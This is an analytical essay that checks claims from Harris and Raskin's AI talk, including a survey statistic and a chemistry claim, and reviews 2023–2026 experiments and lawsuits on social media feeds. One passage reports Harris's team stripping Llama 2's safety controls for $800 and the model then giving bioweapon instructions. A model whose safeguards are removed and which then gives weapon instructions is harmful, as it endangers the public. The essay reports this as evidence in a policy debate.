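The statistic that drew the most criticism came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the talk, Harris and Raskin say the survey found that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI and die out as a result.

AI Impacts had asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10%, so about half of the respondents gave a figure of 10% or more.

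The talk leaves out disempowerment, though people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out. The survey doesn't show how respondents divided their 10% between the two outcomes. The talk also leaves out the word "future" and compares the risk to boarding a plane whose engineers think it may crash. The researchers were estimating the danger from systems that nobody had built, whereas the plane's passengers are about to take off. Lester Holt was more careful in his television report, transcribed in *Video Link*, saying that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI could eventually lead to an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction".

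Critics gave different figures for how many researchers had answered the question about control. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 completed at least part of the survey, and it showed the question to a randomly chosen group of them. The technology reporter Kara Swisher told Harris in an interview that there had been around 150 responses. The Daily Beast gave the number as 3% of the researchers contacted and 20% of the respondents. Twenty per cent of 738 is 148, which agrees with Swisher's figure, while 3% of 4,271 is 128, probably because of rounding.

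The Daily Beast writes that only 3% "answered the question at all", which makes it sound as though the other 97% had declined. Most of the 738 respondents never saw the question. A group of 150 is still small enough to make the result uncertain. If half of them give a figure of 10% or more, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.08,$$

or about eight percentage points in either direction. The share among all the researchers willing to take the survey would then probably be between 42% and 58%, which is close enough to a half for a talk.

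The more serious problem is that about 83% of the researchers contacted did not take part. If researchers who worried about AI were more likely to reply, the survey overstated how common the worry was, and asking more people in the same way would not correct this. AI Impacts has complained that people underestimate how robust its surveys are because they misunderstand its method. Critics have misread the random assignment of questions, for example, but random assignment provides no evidence of what the 83% who did not take part believed.

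The result may also depend on the question's wording. Harris and Raskin used a question about loss of control. AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment by any route, and their median answer was lower, at 5%. Loss of control is only one possible route, so it cannot be more likely than all the routes together. The gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

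In autumn 2023 AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. "Half" is therefore at the top of the range, but the survey supports the looser statement that a large share of researchers took the danger seriously. Months of publicity about AI risk, some of it from Harris and Raskin, may have influenced the answers, and people who are good at building AI systems may not be good at forecasting their effects on the world.

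Harris told Swisher, "Don't trust one survey," probably after he had written the *Times* essay. The Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023), which re-released the interview on 2 June, says that he had "recently" sat down with Swisher, and the essay was by then ten weeks old. The Daily Beast instead reports that he built the essay around that same survey weeks after the interview, which would be rather damning.

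The essay improved on the talk by mentioning disempowerment. But it also said that over 700 researchers had taken part in the survey and that half of those surveyed had given this answer, when only about a fifth of the participants had answered the question. The survey did not cover social media, so although it made the second contact with AI sound more urgent, it could not support the claim that humanity had lost the first.

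### ChatGPT and chemistry

On 26 March, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He added that nobody had programmed it to do so, that it "decided to teach itself", and that something was coming that people were not ready for. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source who traced the post to Harris and Raskin's presentation.

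The attribution is plausible because Murphy's wording is so close to theirs. He could not have taken it from the public video, which CHT did not release until 5 April, but he could have attended a briefing, seen a private copy or listened to the podcast that came out two days before his post. He is the clearest case of a legislator repeating something from the talk. However, he repeated the chemistry claim, and his post does not mention social media.

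CHT's list of sources for the talk gives a preprint, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, as the basis for the claim. The preprint describes adapting GPT-3, a language model trained on a vast amount of internet text, to answer chemical questions, such as what properties a molecule has. The aim was to help chemists who have too little data to train a specialized program. The adapted model often did about as well as machine-learning models built for the same tasks, or better, especially when there were few examples to learn from.

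The claim changed as it passed from one speaker to the next:

| | Which system | What it had supposedly done |
|---|---|---|
| The preprint | GPT-3 | Solved chemistry tasks after researchers adapted it |
| The talk, 9 March | ChatGPT | Silently taught itself research-grade chemistry, and become able to explain how to make nerve gas |
| Murphy's post, 26 March | ChatGPT | Decided to teach itself advanced chemistry, then offered the knowledge to anyone who asked |

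The talk presents a result about an adapted model as a claim about a product that over 100 million people could use. It also moves from predicting the properties of molecules to giving instructions for making nerve gas with materials from a hardware shop, a different ability that would need a different test. Murphy then added that the system had decided to teach itself. The speakers had said that "golems" taught themselves, and also that they did not mean these systems had minds or goals, but a listener could easily remember only the first statement.

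Researchers answered Murphy within hours. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told him that every sentence was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she writes that this reply became the most popular thing she had ever posted on Twitter. She explains that ChatGPT does not decide to learn anything, because its developers train it to model the text they give it, and that text included plenty of chemistry. The linguist Emily Bender made the same point to Gizmodo Australia, adding that ChatGPT answers questions from the public because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so.

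Mitchell's "every sentence" was too strong, because Murphy was roughly right that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to learn complicated chemistry, if he meant that nobody wrote chemical rules into it or set out to make it a chemist. The model learned chemistry along with everything else in its training text. The talk made the more careful point that developers find out what a model can do only after they release it, and Mitchell's correction does little to refute that. She accepts that there is a lot researchers do not understand about these systems, but thinks the idea that nobody can explain them is exaggerated and helps companies sell them.

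Bender and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also said that chatbots only mimic the form of human language without understanding it. This claim was much more contentious than their correction of Murphy, which did not depend on it. It also would not settle the safety question, because a system without understanding can still give someone accurate instructions. Raskin had tried to answer this view in the talk with an AI-generated picture of a plastic mascot melting in a bowl of hot soup. He thought the melting showed that the model had learned something about plastic and heat, beyond "statistical contingencies". One picture is weak evidence for that, and the exchange on Twitter did not resolve the question.

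Murphy stood by his main point. He accused his critics of trying to "terminology shame" policymakers, and said that he had used "learn" and "teach itself" as shorthand. He wrote that his real concern was that handing so many human functions over to AI could be disastrous, and that there was no serious conversation about it. He later wrote that the criticism was meant to bully politicians away from regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange because she and many others who had corrected him also wanted transparency and accountability from technology companies.

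Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, took a milder view. She told Gizmodo Australia that Murphy was a lawmaker "learning in public" and that there was nothing wrong with making mistakes along the way. Her view of Murphy is reasonable, but he had more than a million followers and had apparently picked up the mistake from people who presented themselves as explaining what insiders knew.

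### The charge of an organized campaign

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, was the harshest of Murphy's critics. He told VentureBeat that there was an "organized campaign of fear-mongering" aimed at the most powerful people. As evidence, he cited opinion pieces about sentient machines and a "show-and-tell" with deepfakes in Washington and San Francisco. He did not name Harris and Raskin, but they had just given a presentation with cloned voices in both cities.

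If he meant them, he was right that the campaign was organized. CHT wrote in its podcast notes that it had taken the slides to heads of institutions and large media companies. But he called the campaign disinformation, which implies an intention to deceive, while admitting he did not know who was behind it or what they wanted. Harris and Raskin stated their purpose openly, and an error about chemistry is consistent with people believing what they say and not checking it carefully enough.

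His complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss. He wanted politicians to deal with AI that was already hurting people. For example, the IRS was auditing Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers, which he blamed on an automated decision system unrelated to chatbots. West similarly worried that excitement about AI's future would distract people from how much of it depended on a few companies.

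The first-contact claim could have supported an argument for regulating the AI that people already had. Feeds are AI systems that don't generate content. They were already in use, and by 2023 researchers and regulators had years of evidence about them to argue over. Harris and Raskin instead spent a few minutes on the claim and most of an hour on language models, and presented the harm from feeds as a lesson for the next technology.

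In *AI Myths and Misconceptions*, a podcast episode from 11 May 2023, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) responded to some of the reaction. The episode says the talk had been so popular that mistaken ideas about AI were hindering progress, and it lists five. One is that China makes it too risky for the country to slow down, and another is that AI is just a tool. CHT attributes all five to other people, and the list doesn't include the chemistry claim or the survey.

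In its discussion of the fifth "myth", CHT adds to the argument by saying that the biggest risk comes from ordinary uses of AI, and only a smaller part from bad actors. The talk had mostly given examples of misuse, so the newer position makes the second contact more like the first. But it makes the harm harder to demonstrate, and the episode notes refer only generally to harms from speeding up everyday processes.

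### Meetings with politicians, and an interview with Glenn Beck

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, had met Harris by the end of March. His spokesperson told Axios that Warner had also met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI. She listed possible regulation, projections of future development, and national security as the topics of these meetings. Harris may well have brought up social media, since he rarely discussed AI without it, but her list does not show whether he did or whether Warner found the comparison useful.

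Harris was also one of many people trying to educate Congress that month. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had toured Washington soon after ChatGPT's release. The chief operating officer of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind spent a week there, and IBM helped run a primer for the Congressional AI caucus. An experienced lobbyist told Axios that small companies struggled to get the same access. Legislators who later worried about AI could have got the concern from any of these visitors or from using ChatGPT.

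In May, Harris appeared on the podcast of Glenn Beck, a conservative commentator whose audience CHT would not have reached through the *New York Times*. According to The Daily Beast, Harris compared public chatbots to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it, and to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. When Beck suggested throwing it into the volcano, Harris heartily agreed.

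Beck had clearly heard a version of the warning and passed it on to his listeners. But in the story, throwing the ring into the volcano destroys it for good, whereas Harris and Raskin had asked in March for a slower public release and had said that research could continue. The metaphor was easier to remember than the proposal, and Beck's listeners could have come away thinking that Harris wanted to get rid of AI. Harris gave them some reason to think so when he told Beck that he would refuse a cure for cancer that could have saved his late mother if the AI that offered it also released "some demon into the world".

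President Biden met a group of AI experts, including Harris, in San Francisco on 20 June. Harris's inclusion shows that the White House considered him worth hearing, but not that Biden got the comparison with social media from him. More than two months earlier, in early April, Biden had told his science advisers that social media had already illustrated the harm that powerful technologies can do without safeguards. He might have picked this up indirectly from the March briefings, but politicians had been attacking social media companies for years, and someone who already thought Congress had acted too late on Facebook could have seen without Harris's help that it might do the same with AI.

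On 13 September senators held a closed forum on AI with technology executives and some of their critics, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Harris. People familiar with the discussion told reporters about an exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg. Harris said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to remove the safety controls from Llama 2, a language model that Meta let anyone download, and that the model had then produced instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information on the internet.

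This was probably the best opportunity anyone had in 2023 to put the first-contact claim to the man who ran Facebook, in front of the senators who might act on it. The reported argument was instead about weapons and whether companies should release models for anyone to modify. That argument was useful because a company cannot take back a model it has released in this way. Settling it would have required comparing people using the model with people using only a search engine, to see which group got closer to a working weapon. Harris's demonstration showed that the safety controls were easy to remove, but it could not show how much the model added to what a determined person could already learn.

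### What CHT says it achieved

The Center for Humane Technology says the talk reached 3.6 million views, informed policy discussions "at the highest levels", and introduced ideas such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. It also says the talk encouraged safety teams inside technology companies to push harder.

The view count is the easiest of these to accept. CHT reported 1.6 million YouTube views by 11 May 2023, a very large number for an hour-long talk about policy. The video therefore got nearly half of its eventual views in its first five weeks. The count does not show how many people watched to the end, and viewers who left after five minutes would have heard about extinction but not about first contact.

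Some of those who stayed used the talk. In comments under the video, one viewer wrote that it had provided "a whole raft of material" for a corporate board, and another said they were showing it to middle-school classes. These comments are anonymous and come from people who liked the talk enough to write one, but they describe specific ways viewers intended to use it.

The claims about policy are vaguer. CHT mentions briefings to governors and their offices, which would mean that some of them heard the argument, but it doesn't name the governors or any law or order that they wrote differently as a result. It is also hard to credit the talk with introducing "the AI race", because journalists were using the phrase "AI arms race" before 2023, and the callers who prompted Harris to make the slides had complained to him about such a race.

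The talk may have helped safety teams by giving them something to send to colleagues or by making their concerns sound less eccentric. But by Harris's own account, people inside the laboratories were already worried and had asked him to speak out.

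## 2023 to 2026: what experiments and trials show about the harm done by feeds

In their talk, Harris and Raskin assumed that ranking algorithms had caused the harms they listed. Facebook's internal research showed what its formula spread, but provided much less evidence of how that changed people. Researchers need randomized experiments on feeds to measure those changes, and from 2023 they published several large ones, mostly about politics.

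Many of these studies measure affective polarization, which means dislike of the opposing political side. Researchers usually ask people to rate the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta worked with 17 outside academics on a series of studies of the 2020 US election. In the best known, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that with this feed, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half.

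None of this had a detectable effect on affective polarization, on how far apart people were on political issues, or on what they knew about politics. Two related experiments had similar results. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and the other cut the content they saw from like-minded sources by about a third. In all three experiments, any effect on affective polarization was smaller than about 0.03 standard deviations. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to just ahead of 51% of it.

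These results count against the idea that a ranked feed keeps its readers angry from week to week, and that a few months without it would calm them down. But the people who got the newest-first feed were still exposed to ranking. According to Iyer, they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also have ranked feeds, and they still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook was ranking. Tech Policy Press drew the narrower conclusion that chronological feeds may not improve social media. That counts against Frances Haugen's preferred remedy, but it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking was harmless, because a better ranking might have done better than both feeds.

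Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor assigned to observe the project, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", but he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a ranked feed that, for part of the time, showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

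A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the original results, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. If the newest-first feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, a ranked feed of the same length contained about 59. Suppose the emergency changes had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts that the ranked feed would otherwise have shown. Without them it would have contained

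$$\frac{59.1}{0.76} \approx 78,$$

so the ranked feed would still have looked better, but by about half as much. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods only partly overlap, so this is no more than a guide to the size of the problem.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than it weakens the finding about polarization, because Bagchi and colleagues measured views of news articles and had no data on readers' feelings. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have made people more hostile while the emergency version did not, but nobody has shown this. The episode shows how quickly a company can change how its feed ranks posts. Some Facebook employees say the company later withdrew the emergency changes for the sake of growth.

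### Changing how much hostility people see

The Meta experiments changed the order of the whole feed, which altered many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed exposure to only one kind of content. Their 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds before the posts appeared on screen, so the researchers did not need X's permission. *Science* published the experiment, and The Decoder reported on it at the time.

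A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw during the first three days, before the extension changed any feeds. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'. A comparison group in each half of the experiment kept the normal feed.

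| Change on a scale of 0 to 100, relative to the comparison group | Hostile posts cut by 91% | Hostile posts raised by 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in a survey the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth, about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, with three years of rising hostility in the United States. This comparison sounds more impressive than the raw figure and could mislead, because the national trend has lasted for decades, whereas the researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended. In that final survey, the effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared.

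The results are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure in the table runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of nearly the same size. People may notice a few extra insults more than the absence of many, but intervals this wide could easily hide a difference between the two effects.

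Still, this is good evidence that what a feed shows can change how people feel about their political opponents, and that a company could reduce the hostility. Participants in both halves used X about as much as their comparison groups did. All of them were Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, and they were recruited in the months before a presidential election. The effect on the average user would probably be smaller.

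The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment doesn't show how much X's own ranking contributed. They found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranking might therefore spread hostility mainly because it spreads politics. Harris describes a more direct route, in which the machine learns that outrage gets engagement.

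### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's ranking as X had built it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked "For you" feed or the newest-first "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Unlike the Meta experiments, this one included many people, about a quarter of the participants, who had already chosen the newest-first feed, so the researchers could see what happened when such people switched to the ranked one.

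| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. People who switched it on became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. They did not become more hostile to the other party or change their own party allegiance.

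The researchers offer a plausible explanation for why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The ranked feed showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began following those accounts. They would still see posts from those accounts after returning to a newest-first feed. If this is right, the Meta experiments could not have detected the algorithm's main effect, because their participants had used a ranked feed for years before anyone switched it off.

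But the people who had chosen a newest-first feed were somewhat older and better educated than other users, which may also affect how they respond. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but the researchers say they cannot rule out differences they did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The change in views seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents.

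For the first-contact claim, this is the best experimental evidence that a ranking algorithm changed what its users thought. However, the algorithm moved their opinions in one political direction without driving the two sides further apart emotionally, whereas Harris's list includes polarization. The experiment also doesn't establish that blind pursuit of engagement produced the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company.

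Posts from news organizations also appeared 58% less often in the algorithm's ranked feed than in the newest-first one, while posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Entertainment posts became more common too. Such a feed could leave a user less informed without making them angrier.

The null result on hostility can be reconciled with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues. X's ranked feed contained about 4 percentage points more political content than the newest-first feed. If a third of that was hostile, as in the later experiment, ranking added about 1.3 points of hostile posts. When Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly 10 points of hostile posts, feelings warmed by 2.1 degrees, and when they added about 2.4 points, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. If the effect is proportional, X's ranking would have cooled feelings by between 0.3 and 1.3 degrees, and the lower figure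 would be very hard to detect. This assumes that ranking made the feed more political without making the political posts more hostile. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues suggests that it did both, in which case the effect would be larger.

### Division without a ranking model

Some researchers now test changes to feeds on simulated users instead of real ones. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), this is partly because platforms have increasingly restricted data access and cooperation with researchers.

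*Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, describes a very simple simulated platform. Language models play its users, each with a different personality and political views. The users can post, repost and follow one another, but the platform doesn't use a model to predict what will engage each of them. Even so, they formed groups of like-minded people, a small elite received most of the attention, and the politically extreme had outsized influence. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six previously proposed remedies, such as hiding the number of likes and promoting posts that appeal to both sides. The improvements were mostly modest. A newest-first feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content a further advantage.

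If real platforms work like this, much of the harm comes from letting people choose whom to follow and what to repost, and it would remain if the AI were removed. That would seriously weaken the case for blaming humanity's first AI. But the simulated users learned human behavior from internet text, some of it written to do well in ranked feeds, so they may have brought the effects of ranking into a platform that had none. The simulation shows that division can arise without an engagement model, but it can't measure how much such a model adds on a real platform.

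### Effects on one person and effects on a country

Supporters of the first-contact claim can reply with Narayanan's point about platforms' own tests, that comparing two groups of users misses any harm that reaches both. Suppose a person's hostility depends on how hostile their own feed is, and also on how hostile everybody else's is:

$$h_i = a\,f_i + b\,\bar{f}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the hostility of person *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of hostile content in that person's feed, and *f̄* is the average across the country. The second term matters if politicians become harsher to do well in the feed, or if journalists report quarrels from it.

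An experiment changes the individual feeds (*f<sub>i</sub>*) of a few thousand people and leaves the average feed (*f̄*) almost unchanged, so it measures *a*. If every platform changed its ranking, the effect would be *a* + *b*. If *a* were 0.03 and *b* were 0.5, a well-run experiment would measure an effect of 0.03 and miss most of the harm. Experiments may also understate the harm because a few weeks of a different feed may do little to undo ten years of the old one.

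But all of these experiments are equally compatible with *b* being zero, or negative if feeds take people away from something worse, such as partisan television. The experiments can't measure *b*, so the claim that it is large needs separate evidence.

Some of the evidence makes it unlikely that feeds were the main cause of polarization. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, and feeds didn't exist for much of that time. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found in 2017 that polarization had risen most since 1996 among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as the elderly. Some other countries took up social media just as eagerly and became less polarized. Feeds may still have made a smaller contribution. The European parties that told Facebook they had changed their tone to suit its formula give us a reason to think so,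 but their accounts don't show how much feeds contributed.

### Whether people get what they want

A feed could also fail its users without changing their politics. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement ranking selected for them. When the researchers reordered posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it also risked showing people less from the other political side. Satisfying each user better might therefore do some harm to public debate, and a platform that aims to give people what they want still has to decide how to handle that trade-off.

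In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to limit their phone use and offered them tools to restrict it. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They attributed this partly to habit, because people who temporarily cut down kept using their phones less after the payments stopped. This is better evidence for Harris's claim about compulsive use than anything he cited in the talk, although a newest-first feed can also be habit-forming.

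Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a different reason people might use a product they dislike. They asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed, and the average was $59. But the students would have paid $28 to have everybody at their university leave, including themselves. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many students apparently stayed on the platforms because others did, and would have preferred that the platforms not exist. This resembles what Harris calls entanglement, at the level of a group of friends. An experiment that removes one person at a time from a platform would measure only what that person loses by being left out.

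### Extreme videos on YouTube

Chaslot measured YouTube's recommendations in 2016 and 2017, before the company changed them in 2019. Later research is less alarming. According to Gauthier and colleagues, several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which an algorithm shows people only what they already agree with.

The studies do not all agree. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts trained to look like viewers with different politics. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as they kept following recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme ideologically, but a growing share came from channels that promoted conspiracy theories or similar material. That share never exceeded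 2.5%, though more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

An automated account that always clicks on recommendations may not behave like a person. To address this, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of bots that were given the same real person's viewing history. One bot then watched the videos that person had actually watched next, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bot that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. This suggests that by then people were finding extreme videos mostly through their own choices, such as subscriptions, searches and links from other sites.

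Neither study measured whether the videos changed anyone's opinions. In 2025 Liu and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of a video site with real YouTube videos, and some of these people got recommendations slanted towards one side. The slant affected which videos people chose but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes. Participants watched only for a short time, so the experiments cannot rule out a slower change. Russell's argument that recommenders reshape people's tastes to make them predictable requires such a change, and no study of YouTube has demonstrated it.

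The later research also cannot rule out that the system Chaslot measured led many people to extreme videos. YouTube may have done this before 2019 and then largely stopped, and outside researchers cannot rerun the old algorithm.

### Teenagers' mental health

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since about 2012. His evidence includes the timing of the rise, which occurred in several countries as phones spread, and the finding that heavy users, especially girls, report more symptoms. The psychologist Candice Odgers disagreed in a review for *Nature* the same year. She wrote that researchers, including herself, had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found small effects, inconsistent effects or none. She suggested that heavy use and depression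 may go together because young people who already have problems use the platforms more.

Experiments should help settle which comes first, but the two sides read them differently. Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments, many of which asked people to cut down on social media, and reported in 2024 that the average effect on mental health was indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed experiments of very different lengths. In their reanalysis, people who gave up social media for less than a week often felt no better or even worse, as one would expect from withdrawal, while those who cut down for longer tended to improve. Their point is reasonable, but they divided the studies after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find a chance pattern.

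The largest trial was part of the 2020 election project. Researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote and compared them with people who deactivated for only one week. Iyer gives the samples as 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In a 2025 paper on emotional state, Allcott and colleagues reported that a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.04 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the middle of the population to just ahead of 52% of it. The benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to be concentrated among women under 25, but the researchers described this comparison as exploratory. All the participants were adults, so the trial did not directly test the effect on 13-year-old girls.

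A person who quits Instagram while their friends stay on it may miss out on what those friends are doing, which could hide part of the benefit of quitting. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin avoided this problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) by studying whole colleges. Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, so they could compare students' answers to health surveys at colleges with and without it. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. They think the most likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with one another.

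This is some of the best evidence that social media harmed young people, but it fits the first-contact claim badly because Facebook did not yet use machine learning to rank posts when it spread through the colleges. If comparison with other students caused the harm, the platform could cause it without AI. Ranking may have increased the harm later by putting the most envied photographs first, but the deactivation trials cannot test this, because people who leave Instagram give up the ranking, the photographs, the messages and the late-night use all at once. The experiment on X separated ranking from the rest of the platform and found no significant effect on well-being in either direction, again among adults.

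Australia may provide a test on whole groups of friends, because in December 2025 it began requiring the main platforms to keep out children under 16. The rule covers the entire country, so researchers will have to compare Australian teenagers with those elsewhere or with slightly older Australians. Many of the children may also find ways around the rule.

### What the juries decided

In March 2026 two American juries reached verdicts against social media companies. The more important verdict for the argument about addiction came in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., had sued over harm she said the platforms did to her as a child. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as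 defendants.

Section 230, an American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* describes how they pointed to endless feeds, videos that start by themselves and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff had seen. Jurors had to decide whether the companies had been negligent, whether they had failed to warn users of a known danger, and whether their negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Her lawyers did not have to prove that social media was the only or main cause.

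Meta argued that her difficult home life explained her problems and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist testified that activity on the platforms could "make or break her mood". YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media and that she had averaged one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

After nine days of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found Meta and YouTube liable on every count. They awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. The punitive award rested on a finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". In California, that can include knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the finding doesn't mean that the companies wanted to hurt the plaintiff. Jurors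 also decided that the companies knew their platforms could be bad for minors, which makes it harder to describe the harm as unforeseen.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's laws on child exploitation and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. That case is less relevant to the first-contact claim, because a platform can expose children to predators no matter how it ranks the posts in their feeds.

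The Los Angeles verdict may seem to contradict the trials in which leaving Instagram made so little difference, but the jurors and the researchers were answering different questions. The researchers estimated an average over thousands of people, whereas the jurors judged what had happened to one. Suppose Instagram harms 2% of its users severely, by two standard deviations, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then

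$$0.02 \times 2 = 0.04,$$

which is what Allcott and colleagues found. The same average would appear if Instagram made everybody very slightly less happy, in which case no single user would have much of a claim. The average alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Jurors in an American civil case also usually need to find only that a claim is more likely true than not, and they have to decide on the evidence the lawyers present. Scientists can leave a question open, and normally want other people to repeat a result before they rely on it. The jury could not observe how K.G.M. would have grown up without Instagram. Her case also does not isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, since an app that shows the newest posts first can still have an endless feed and send notifications.

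The verdict matters in practice because hers was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits by families, school districts and states. Six million dollars is trivial for Meta and Google, but thousands of such awards would not be, and together they could bring about the change in incentives that Harris has long asked for.

Both companies have appealed. ABC News reported Meta's appeal in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and YouTube's a few days later (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The higher court will mainly consider whether the trial court applied the law correctly, including how far Section 230 protects the design of a feed. It could overturn the verdict on that ground without deciding whether Instagram harmed K.G.M.

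## 2023 to 2026: whether chatbots repeat the feed's incentive

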